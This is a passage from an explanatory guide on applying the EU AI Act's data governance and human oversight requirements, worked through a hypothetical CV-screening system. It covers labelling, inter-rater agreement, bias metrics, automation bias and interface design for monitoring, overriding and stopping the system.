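The Act defines three kinds of data. Training data are used to fit the model, validation data to tune the learning process, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before release (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). If the provider trains no model, for example because experts wrote the system's rules by hand, Article 10 applies only to the testing data.

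Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the provider's data governance practices must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, whether there are enough data and what gaps remain. Schnitzer and colleagues classed 11 of the article's 19 requirements as dealing with AI-specific risks, more than in any other article they examined.

The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the old applications, the obvious assumption is that "invited" means suitable and "rejected" means unsuitable. Once written down, this assumption is easy to challenge. If the earlier recruiters worked at the pace the provider's researcher observed, most labels record a quick impression. Nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done at an interview, either.

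The bias examination covers biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, need particular attention. If a recruiter accepts a system's wrong "reject" recommendation and the provider trains the next version on that decision, the new version learns the mistake as a correct answer. According to Recital 67 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), biases in historical data can gradually increase and amplify existing discrimination.

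Data must also be "sufficiently representative" and suit the setting in which deployers will use the system. The provider can check this by comparing the kinds of job, languages and CV formats in its data with those in the context-of-use descriptions from its customer visits. Even a large number of CVs from office jobs will provide little information about warehouse applicants.

A random test set can miss errors that affect small groups. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a random set of 200 CVs contains about two from that group. Even if the screener gets a quarter of the group's applications wrong, there is a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that it makes no error on those two. The provider has to add CVs from such groups deliberately, then correct for the extra ones when it calculates overall accuracy.

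### Using sensitive data to find bias

The provider has to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether the screener treats them worse. Health data, like data on ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, belong to the "special categories" that EU data protection law protects most strictly. Sex and age are not in these categories, so the provider can compare women with men under the ordinary data protection rules.

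The 2024 text allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data for bias checks. Article 4a, added in 2026, extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The extension creates no duty to look for bias. According to the recitals, providers can also use the permission to prepare for the high-risk duties before those duties apply.

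The legal test is still strict necessity. The Commission had proposed allowing the processing where it was simply necessary, but the legislators restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had recommended this in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

A provider that relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct bias. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit their reuse, control and document access, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also keep other parties from accessing them. This last condition complicates the bias check on the CV screener because, on a plain reading, the employer can't collect disability data under Article 4a and send them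 to the provider. The employer and provider could instead run the check on the employer's computers, with the provider receiving only the error rates.

Applicants may also leave the question blank if they suspect that the employer will see their answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The provider should test the wording of the question and its accompanying explanation with applicants before relying on the results.

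### Designing the labelling task

Since the old decisions are poor evidence of suitability, the provider asks recruiters to label a new test set. It must first decide what counts as the right answer, which for the screener is the outcome of a careful, eight-minute reading.

The draft guidelines define "suitable" and "unsuitable", give examples of each and explain how to treat borderline cases, such as a foreign qualification or a gap in employment. The labelling screen shows the CV next to the criteria and hides the old decision so that recruiters can't copy it. Recruiters can choose "cannot tell" instead of guessing when part of a CV is missing.

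In the pilot, two or more people label the same small set independently. The team measures their agreement, discusses the cases where the labellers disagreed, and revises the guidelines. Schnitzer and colleagues used this method to classify the Act's requirements. Their four raters started with 21 of the 87 requirements, three from each article, and repeated the cycle until agreement reached their threshold. They then labelled the full set, which included the 21 they had already discussed. This overlap probably raised the final agreement figures, so a provider should measure agreement on CVs that its labellers have not yet seen.

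Remaining disagreements also need a procedure. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had at least two people label each research paper in a set. The labellers discussed their differences, and a third person decided where they could not agree. This process is expensive. The researchers estimated that labelling 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers cost about €6,300 in staff time.

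### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two recruiters label the same 200 CVs, and each marks 80% of them as unsuitable.

| | Recruiter B: suitable | Recruiter B: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter A: suitable | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Recruiter A: unsuitable | 15 | 145 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 CVs, or 85%. That sounds good, but two people who mark most CVs as unsuitable will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

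κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the recruiters had labelled at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "unsuitable" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the CVs and "suitable" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The recruiters' kappa is below 0.61, where "substantial" agreement starts on the scale that Schnitzer and colleagues used. With only 200 CVs, however, the estimate is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.69.

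The table also shows that the recruiters agreed on only 25 of the 55 applicants whom at least one of them considered suitable.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each recruiter had marked half of the CVs as unsuitable, but 0.17 if each had marked 90%. A provider should therefore report the full table along with kappa, and be wary of comparing kappas between jobs with very different shares of suitable applicants.

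Kappa measures how much labellers agree, not whether their labels are right. If two recruiters both mark down every applicant with a career break, they agree perfectly on those CVs but are wrong about many of them.

Disagreement between recruiters sets a minimum for the number of wrong labels. If each CV has one right answer, one of the two recruiters must be wrong about each of the 30 disputed CVs, so at least 30 of the 400 labels, or 7.5%, are wrong. A perfect screener tested against these labels would therefore appear to be wrong at least 7.5% of the time on average, which is more than the real screener's error rate of 5%. The provider can't use such labels to measure that rate until someone has resolved the disputed cases.

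The team can learn more by sorting the disputed CVs by type. About 20 of the 200 applicants will have taken a career break to care for a child. If 12 of the 30 disputes concern these 20 applicants, the recruiters agree on 40% of their CVs and 90% of the others. The likely cause is that the guidelines ask for "recent experience" without saying how recent. The team should settle how recent it must be with the employer, and with a lawyer because of the risk of sex discrimination, before the recruiters label any more CVs.

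### AI suggestions in the labelling interface

Many labelling tools save time by showing a label suggested by an AI, which the person confirms or corrects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people handle such suggestions, using a randomised online experiment with 2,784 participants in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and judged whether each figure was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. They varied three things at random: whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75. They scored participants' answers on the other seven tables, four of which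 came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number of mistakes. This matters for CVs, because if a labeller has to type a reason only when disagreeing with a suggested "reject", more wrong rejections will probably end up in the data. Asking for a reason with either answer removes the incentive to agree, but slows the work.

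Neither the first three figures nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. The knowledge needed to spot an error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the labelling rules. CV labellers face the hardest of these tasks, because they must understand a criterion to judge whether experience meets it.

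Participants with a sceptical view of AI were more accurate than those who favoured it, because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the participants. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. A provider would be premature in selecting labellers by their opinion of AI.

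The accuracy scores are less impressive given that a participant who rejected every figure would have scored 57% (four out of seven). Because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, the results also can't predict how many errors people would catch at the screener's error rate of 5%. Automation bias among overseers is a related problem that needs its own tests. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether suggestions improve labels overall.

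Suggested labels can make agreement between labellers misleading. Beck and colleagues point out that labellers who see the same suggestions may all accept the same wrong ones, which raises kappa. It is safest to have people label a test set without suggestions.

### How labellers' backgrounds matter

Research, mostly on offensive language, has produced mixed results on whether people of different ages, sexes or ethnic backgrounds label data differently. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, offer a possible reason. Some people rate everything more harshly than others, and an analysis that ignores this can mistake a few harsh individuals for a difference between groups. Their statistical model gave each person a separate baseline.

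Two of Maurer and colleagues' datasets contain ratings of online comments, one with 262 people rating Reddit comments for offensiveness and the other with 1,385 people rating social media comments for hate speech. In both, no background characteristic had a clear effect on the ratings by itself, but some had an effect in combination with the text. In the Reddit data, for example, hateful words influenced older people's ratings more than younger people's. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, and Maurer and colleagues advise against generalising from one to another.

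The same method can be used for judging CVs, although that task differs greatly from rating insults. A provider that compares only the average labels of recruiters who are parents with those of recruiters who aren't could find no difference, even if the two groups judge career breaks differently. It has to compare their labels on the CVs where a difference is plausible, such as those with career breaks.

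Linking disagreement between labellers to their characteristics takes more than a handful of people. *GENDIS* (2026), which describes a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, concludes that its three annotators per country were too few. The employer's four recruiters are also too few. The provider could recruit one labeller from each of its 40 customers, keep each person's labels instead of only the majority choice, and record any background information that labellers volunteer.

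The way people label can also change as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz et al., 2026) compared labelling rounds by 25 people, including psychologists, parents and adolescents. The researchers did not assume that a change between rounds was an improvement, because the task had no agreed right answers. The provider can check for such changes by mixing some early CVs into a later batch and examining which labels changed and why.

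*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, does not treat the annotators' consensus as objective truth, because in some tasks different communities may reasonably give different answers. But the CV screener's provider must eventually decide whether a recommendation was right. It can still report accuracy separately for the CVs on which careful readers disagreed.

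### Datasheets for datasets

A datasheet is a structured document that describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, and suitable uses. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, modelling it on the data sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet covers only the data, and other documents describe the model and the system.

*Annex IV* of the Act requires the technical documentation to include, where relevant, "data requirements in terms of datasheets". These must describe the training methods and the training data, including the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. A separate point requires information about validation and testing data. The annex prescribes no layout, but *TechOps* (2025) offers templates.

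A useful entry would give more detail than "labelled by experienced recruiters", from which a reader would learn almost nothing. For example, it would state that two recruiters from one employer labelled 200 CVs without AI suggestions, that kappa was 0.53, that 12 of the 30 disputes concerned career breaks, and what the provider changed as a result.

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help the engineers who read them. *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports this benefit from a study in which engineers thought aloud while working on a problem with a flawed dataset. However, noticing a problem in a study session is easier than delaying a release because of it, and a datasheet can help only if its author recorded the relevant facts.

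Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently included how annotators were recruited and how much they labelled, but often omitted their training, pay, language skills and social background, as well as agreement values and how disputes were settled. Reporting improved over time but remained uneven. The study covered academic papers rather than compliance files, but a provider can expect the same gaps if it asks engineers to fill in a datasheet at the end of a project. It is better to record each fact when the work happens.

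### Tools for exploring bias

Interactive tools let an analyst divide data or a model's results into groups and compare them. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) list several such tools, including IBM's Fairness 360, Google's What-If and LinkedIn's Fairness Toolkit. They criticise the Act for setting no measurable criterion of fairness and propose a dashboard that shows several metrics, each with an explanation.

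The choice of metric can decide whether the analyst sees a problem. In the uneven case, 50 of the screener's 100 monthly errors concern the 200 applicants with a career break. This example assumes that 20% of the applicants in each group are suitable.

| | Career break (200 applicants) | Others (1,800 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 40 | 360 |
| Suitable applicants with an "invite" | 15 | 335 |
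| Unsuitable applicants with an "invite" | 25 | 25 |
| Share of all applicants with an "invite" | 20% | 20% |
| Share of suitable applicants with an "invite" | 37.5% | 93% |

Demographic parity compares the share of each group that receives a favourable result. The screener passes this test because the share is 20% for both groups. Equal opportunity compares the share of suitable applicants in each group who receive a favourable result, and the screener fails this test badly. Setting a single metric in law, as Teodorescu and colleagues want, would make compliance easier to check, but this screener would have complied if legislators had chosen demographic parity.

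Measuring equal opportunity requires knowing which applicants are suitable, so the result is only as reliable as the labels. If the labellers had also marked as unsuitable the 25 applicants with career breaks whom the screener wrongly rejects, the tool would count only 15 suitable applicants in that group and show the screener as having accepted all of them.

People can also misread the tools. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched data scientists use visual model-explanation tools on a dataset with planted faults. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This is indirect evidence about bias tools, because the tools in the study explained models instead of comparing groups. Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, studied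 bias tools directly through think-aloud interviews and a survey. Practitioners needed more help applying the toolkits to their own field and discussing the results with non-technical colleagues.

Recruiters and applicants should help choose which groups to compare. An analyst who tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level can expect about two false alarms even if the screener treats them all alike, so it makes sense to start with groups for which someone can name a likely cause of error. The tool can compare only groups that are recorded in the data. Most applicant databases have a field for age but not for career breaks, so the provider has to add one before the tool can compare applicants with and without them.

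## Interfaces for monitoring, interpreting and overriding a system

Better data will reduce the screener's errors but not eliminate them. Recruiters have to find the remaining wrong recommendations using what the screen shows them. Article 14(4) lists the abilities overseers need in points (a) to (e).

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the only specific feature it names is a stop button "or a similar procedure". *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) makes the same point about the provisional text of early 2024, which sets requirements for oversight tools without prescribing the tools. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out.

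### Showing limits, drift and alerts

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Showing a limit on screen when it applies is more useful than only describing it in the instructions for use, which a recruiter will not be reading while working through applications. If the provider tested the screener only on office jobs and the employer opens a warehouse vacancy, the screen should show that the screener was not tested on such jobs, or the system should give no recommendation.

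*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents questions for providers, developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One question is how the deployer will find out that a CV comes from outside the groups on which the provider tested the system.

The provider has to build such a check deliberately. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says it is a common mistake to assume that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their limits, and even one that detects high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers gave it a way to defer. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with the declared income.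 The CV screener could do the same when the dates in the CV and the application form differ.

Overseers also need to see drift, a gradual change in the input or the system's performance. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* links automated drift tracking to point (a), because it helps people understand what the system can do over its lifetime, and to point (e), because a decline can prompt them to intervene. For the screener, the simplest display is a chart of the share of applicants given an "invite", normally 20%. On a day with 100 applications, the standard deviation is four (√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8)), so 14 or 26 invites would not be unusual. Over a week of 500 applications, it is about nine, or 1.8 percentage points, so a fall from 20% to 14% would stand out. A weekly chart for the team leader is therefore more useful than a daily one for recruiters.

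The chart would still not show the problem with career breaks, because the screener invites the same share of applicants with a break as without one. Somebody also has to reread individual applications to find it.

Alerts can help recruiters choose which applications to read carefully. Suppose the screener flags 60% of its wrong recommendations and 15% of its correct ones. On an average day, it will flag three wrong recommendations and about 14 correct ones. The four recruiters have time to read 36 applications carefully. If they read the 17 flagged ones and 19 others chosen at random, they will carefully read about 3.5 of the day's five wrong recommendations, compared with 1.8 if they choose all 36 at random.

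But more than four in five flags are unfounded, and each recruiter sees less than one justified flag a day. People who get many unfounded alerts stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The best evidence comes from hospitals. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

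A stricter threshold might flag 30% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the correct ones. Together, the recruiters would see about four flags a day, a third of them justified, but 70% of the wrong recommendations would go unflagged. Recruiters may also start to assume that the system has cleared any unflagged application. The provider can also limit fatigue in other ways, for example by stating the reason for each flag and dropping any type of flag that recruiters nearly always dismiss with good reason.

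### Countering automation bias

Point (b) requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness alone is weak protection, yet a provider could argue that a permanent banner reading "AI can make mistakes" meets this requirement. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

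The interface can instead use a decide-first design, which asks for the recruiter's provisional view before showing the recommendation, as the provider's risk table proposed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 participants who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

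Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A provider that chooses its interface by user satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that reduces over-reliance. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The main comparison grouped the three designs, so it is weaker evidence for the decide-first design on its own. Choosing ingredients is also very different from screening job applicants professionally, so the results may not apply to that work.

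Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses this mode before release and in training to see whether people catch the errors. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision. This mode helps the employer find out how much its recruiters over-rely on the screener, but it does not change the interface they use every day.

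### Confidence scores and close rankings

Point (c) requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output. A common aid is a confidence score, which the EDPS recommends for decision-support systems. The score is calibrated if it roughly matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of recommendations marked "90%" are correct.

Confidence scores can be calibrated on average but not for a particular group. If the screener showed "95% confident" for every applicant, the label would match its overall error rate of 5%. But in the uneven case, the screener is wrong about a quarter of the applicants with a career break, so the label would reassure recruiters about the applications they should read most carefully. The provider therefore has to check calibration for each group as well as overall.

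Even a good confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted people's income levels with AI help. Seeing the AI's confidence score helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. The paper suggests that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A recruiter, for example, may know that a local employer's job titles understate what its staff do.

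Recruiters can also misread scores that rank applicants. A recruiter who sees scores of 73 and 71 will probably think the first applicant is better, but this two-point difference means nothing if rewording a CV without changing its content shifts the score by four points. Punzi and colleagues propose that providers explain how they tell deployers about candidates whose scores show no statistically significant difference. The interface could group such candidates in one band, in random order, instead of showing individual scores.

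### When explanations help

An explanation can highlight phrases, show similar past cases or give a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the result. AESIA recommends using counterfactuals, suiting the language to the reader and letting the reader move from general information to detail. For the screener, a counterfactual might read: "With two years of payroll experience, the recommendation would be 'invite'." A recruiter who has just seen two years of payroll work in the CV will notice the mistake.

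The law does not specify a method for interpreting outputs. Griesel and Matschak doubt that an explanation that is only machine-readable would be enough. They find it unclear whether the method must be state of the art, but think the wording might cover even an outdated one if it still leads to correct interpretations. Punzi and colleagues also ask whether an explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output. This is a particular concern with language models, which can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result.

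Some designs present the evidence for and against each option instead of giving a single recommendation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 450 people in Germany. The participants reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and had to choose the legal provision that each post violated. They were split into three groups of 150. One group had no AI help, another saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Each participant saw two illegal posts among ten harmless ones. In the groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

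| Share of participants who chose the correct provision | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large and statistically robust. The 4.7-point disadvantage when it was right could be due to chance, although the study could not show that the two designs were equally good. Arguments also took longer to read, with a median decision time of 236 seconds against 204.

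Which design is better overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the screener's error rate of 5%, these figures would give 84.7% correct decisions with a single recommendation (0.95 × 86.7 + 0.05 × 46.0) and 81.6% with arguments. Arguments give more correct decisions only when more than about 14% of recommendations are wrong. If the 4.7-point difference when the AI is right is due to chance, arguments are better at any error rate. They may also be worth a small loss in accuracy if they prevent wrong rejections, which do the most harm.

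A provider could therefore show the arguments only for flagged applications, about 17% of which have a wrong recommendation in the earlier example. This would add about two minutes to each recruiter's day, compared with 13 minutes if every application came with arguments. The percentages come from laypeople classifying posts, so the provider would have to measure its own before relying on this calculation.

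Wrong provisions misled participants most when they were close to the right one, and this is also where the arguments helped most. The arguments added much less benefit when the provision was clearly irrelevant. They did not improve the reasons that participants wrote for their reports, so a recruiter's written reason may be poor evidence of careful thought. Many of the arguments were also deliberately minimal, and a model that argued fluently for every option might mislead people more.

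Other experiments suggest that results on explanations conflict partly because explanations that are hard to check mostly persuade people to accept the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. By contrast, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

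Most rejections in CV screening are based on something the system did not find. To check the statement "No evidence of payroll experience", a recruiter has to read the whole CV. The screen could instead show the two or three passages that come closest to the criterion, with the reason the system did not count each one. The recruiter can check those in seconds, but any passage the system overlooked will still not appear.

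### Disregarding, overriding and reversing the output

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. In the screener, a recruiter disregards a recommendation by hiding it and deciding from the CV alone. To override it, the recruiter enters "invite" where the system recommended "reject". Reversing means undoing a decision already entered, which is easy until the rejection email goes out. Holding these emails until the end of the next working day would give recruiters time to correct a mistake.

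Overriding an AI's output should take no more effort than accepting it. In the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to enter a correction whenever they rejected an AI's figure rejected fewer figures. A large "confirm" button next to an override that requires three clicks and a typed reason would probably have the same effect. Sometimes a recruiter can see that something is wrong but can't settle it alone, so the interface needs more than confirm and override buttons. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also includes flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions.

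There is disagreement about whether a person must approve every output before it takes effect. AESIA usually recommends this approach, called human-in-the-loop, for high-risk systems, even at high volume. It advises against human-on-the-loop, in which the system acts and a person can step in afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights is hard to undo. However, a person who approves every output without scrutiny provides no meaningful oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that oversight in the sense of Article 14 implies the on-the-loop role, in which an overseer can intervene in any decision without being a necessary part of each one.

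The text of the law does not settle whether a person must approve each output. Griesel and Matschak note that legislators did not adopt an earlier Commission idea that outputs should take effect only after a person has validated them. AESIA's concern about irreversible harm is convincing for wrong rejections, but with three minutes per application, approval easily becomes a formality. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it operated autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The employer can combine approval with monitoring by having recruiters decide on each application while the team leader watches the overall pattern and rereads a sample.

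### Stopping in a safe state

Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Griesel and Matschak explain this qualification by noting that switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. The European Parliament had also wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk, but this was dropped during the negotiations. AESIA calls for a mechanism to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and allows for a business continuity plan to restore the process afterwards.

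If someone stops the CV screener, it should issue no new recommendations, hold all unsent rejections and return undecided applications to the queue in order of arrival. It should also keep a list of the decisions recruiters made with its help since the suspected fault began. A badly designed stop might leave half of the queue sorted by the faulty scores or let the waiting rejection emails go out.

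Recruiters must also be able to handle the extra work when the screener is stopped. They can carefully read 36 applications a day without it, so the backlog would grow by 64 a day. A team leader who knows this will hesitate to press the button. Being able to stop the screener for a single vacancy or type of job helps. Punzi and colleagues likewise ask providers which limits on workload and queues are needed to guarantee that people can intervene in time.

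### What overseers asked for in co-design workshops

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who had marked student tests to oversee an AI that did the marking, and then to design a better interface. The 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, worked in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychologists, mostly doctoral students. Each group met for two sessions of two hours.

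In the first session, participants received two exercises with 41 answers each on paper, along with the AI's points and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the marking, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by marking every test again themselves but soon found they could not finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Recruiters who are told to "check" 25 recommendations may well react the same way.

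The participants then said they wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, and to understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses and how it reached a mark. They also wanted their contribution to matter and to discuss difficult cases with colleagues. In the second session they drew paper interfaces with filters, confidence scores, progress bars and a separate area for borderline cases, such as students just below the pass mark. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors.

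Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test and kept only a button to finish the task. They felt that deciding on every test drew them back into marking. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

For hiring, this solution conflicts with AESIA's preference for human-in-the-loop, because tests that nobody opened would keep the AI's mark. The underlying problem is still relevant, and the screener can address it by flagging the applications that recruiters need to read in full. Some participants chose the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, and recruiters might similarly use the filters to avoid the long, unusual CVs in which errors are more likely.

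Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a theory of good work design to produce 12 considerations for oversight interfaces. Some of them conflict. For example, two groups wanted an AI with a human-like or animal appearance, which might make the work more pleasant but could increase over-reliance. The workshops are a good source of design ideas, but nobody tested whether the paper interfaces helped people catch more errors. The participants were young academics who did the task once, not employees who do it every day.

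### The draft European standard and the Spanish guidance

Like the draft on risk management, the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has reached the enquiry stage. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its notice, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The British standards body BSI's notice, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

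DIN's public table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review of outputs, alert-triggered intervention by a person, and continuous monitoring while the system runs. None of these headings refers to approving each output in advance, which AESIA recommends, although the draft has separate clauses on preventing unreviewed outputs in remote biometric identification.

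Retrospective review would suit the screener, but how well it detects errors depends on which decisions are sampled. In the uneven case, 50 of the 1,600 monthly "reject" recommendations are wrong. If recruiters follow them all and the team leader rereads 20 rejections at random, the team leader has a 53% chance of finding no error. Half of the wrong rejections are among the 160 rejected applicants with a career break, so a random sample of 20 from that group would contain about three wrong rejections.

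The contents list also has headings for the time available to react, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, and limits on how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. The headings most closely related to each ability in Article 14(4) can be compared with the Spanish measures.

| Ability | AESIA's guidance | Closest headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
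| (a) Understand and monitor | Transparency about capabilities and limitations | Continuous monitoring measures |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Forced-error mode, training | Awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias |
| (c) Interpret | Suitable language, increasing detail, counterfactuals | Output interpretation support, training material |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Usually human-in-the-loop | Disregard, override, reverse |
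| (e) Stop | Immediate deactivation | Safe state transition |

AESIA's guide dates from 10 December 2025 and grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out the Act's requirements with the authorities. It is free and gives worked examples, but it is not legally binding, and it refers to an earlier draft standard that still covered logging, transparency and oversight together. Neither the guide nor the draft standard currently gives the screener's provider a presumption of conformity. A sensible provider would use the guide for ideas and keep disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping as separate functions, so it can adapt each one when the final standard appears.

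### The CV screener before and after redesign

In the original screener, a recruiter opens an application and sees "Reject" and a score of 71 in large type, followed by a paragraph of reasons. The CV is on a separate tab. A large button confirms the recommendation, while the override is in a menu and requires a typed reason. Rejection emails go out immediately, and only the provider can switch the system off.

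| Before | After | Point of Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| The manual lists the limits | The screen marks unreadable CVs and untested types of job, and gives no recommendation for them | (a) |
| Nobody sees changes over time | The team leader has a weekly chart of recommendations and rereads a targeted sample | (a) |
| The recommendation comes first | The CV and the criteria come first, and the recommendation appears after a provisional view | (b) |
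| Every applicant has an exact score | Applicants with no meaningful difference share a band | (c) |
| A paragraph justifies the result | Each criterion links to the closest passages in the CV, and flagged cases also show arguments for and against | (b), (c) |
| Overriding takes more work than confirming | "Invite" and "reject" have equal buttons and the same short list of reasons, next to "ask a colleague" | (d) |
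| Rejection emails go out at once | Emails wait until the end of the next working day, with an undo button | (d) |
| Only the provider can stop the system | The team leader can stop it for one vacancy or for all, which also holds unsent emails | (e) |

The flag for a careful reading should appear with the CV but not reveal whether the system recommends "invite" or "reject", because the reviewer is meant to decide before seeing the recommendation.

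The new screen takes longer to use. A recruiter spends 12.5 minutes entering 25 provisional views and another 32 minutes reading four flagged applications carefully. Of the 75 minutes available, about 30 remain for the other 21 applications, or less than a minute and a half each. The provider could ask for a provisional view on fewer applications, but that would weaken the protection against automation bias. Otherwise the employer has to give its recruiters more time or fewer applications.

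## Designing the overseer's job

A recruiter who has 90 seconds for each application, doesn't know the trade, or earns a bonus for speed will miss wrong recommendations, however well the screen is designed. The employer controls these conditions, and the provider can only describe what they should be, so someone has to design the recruiter's job as well as the screen.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

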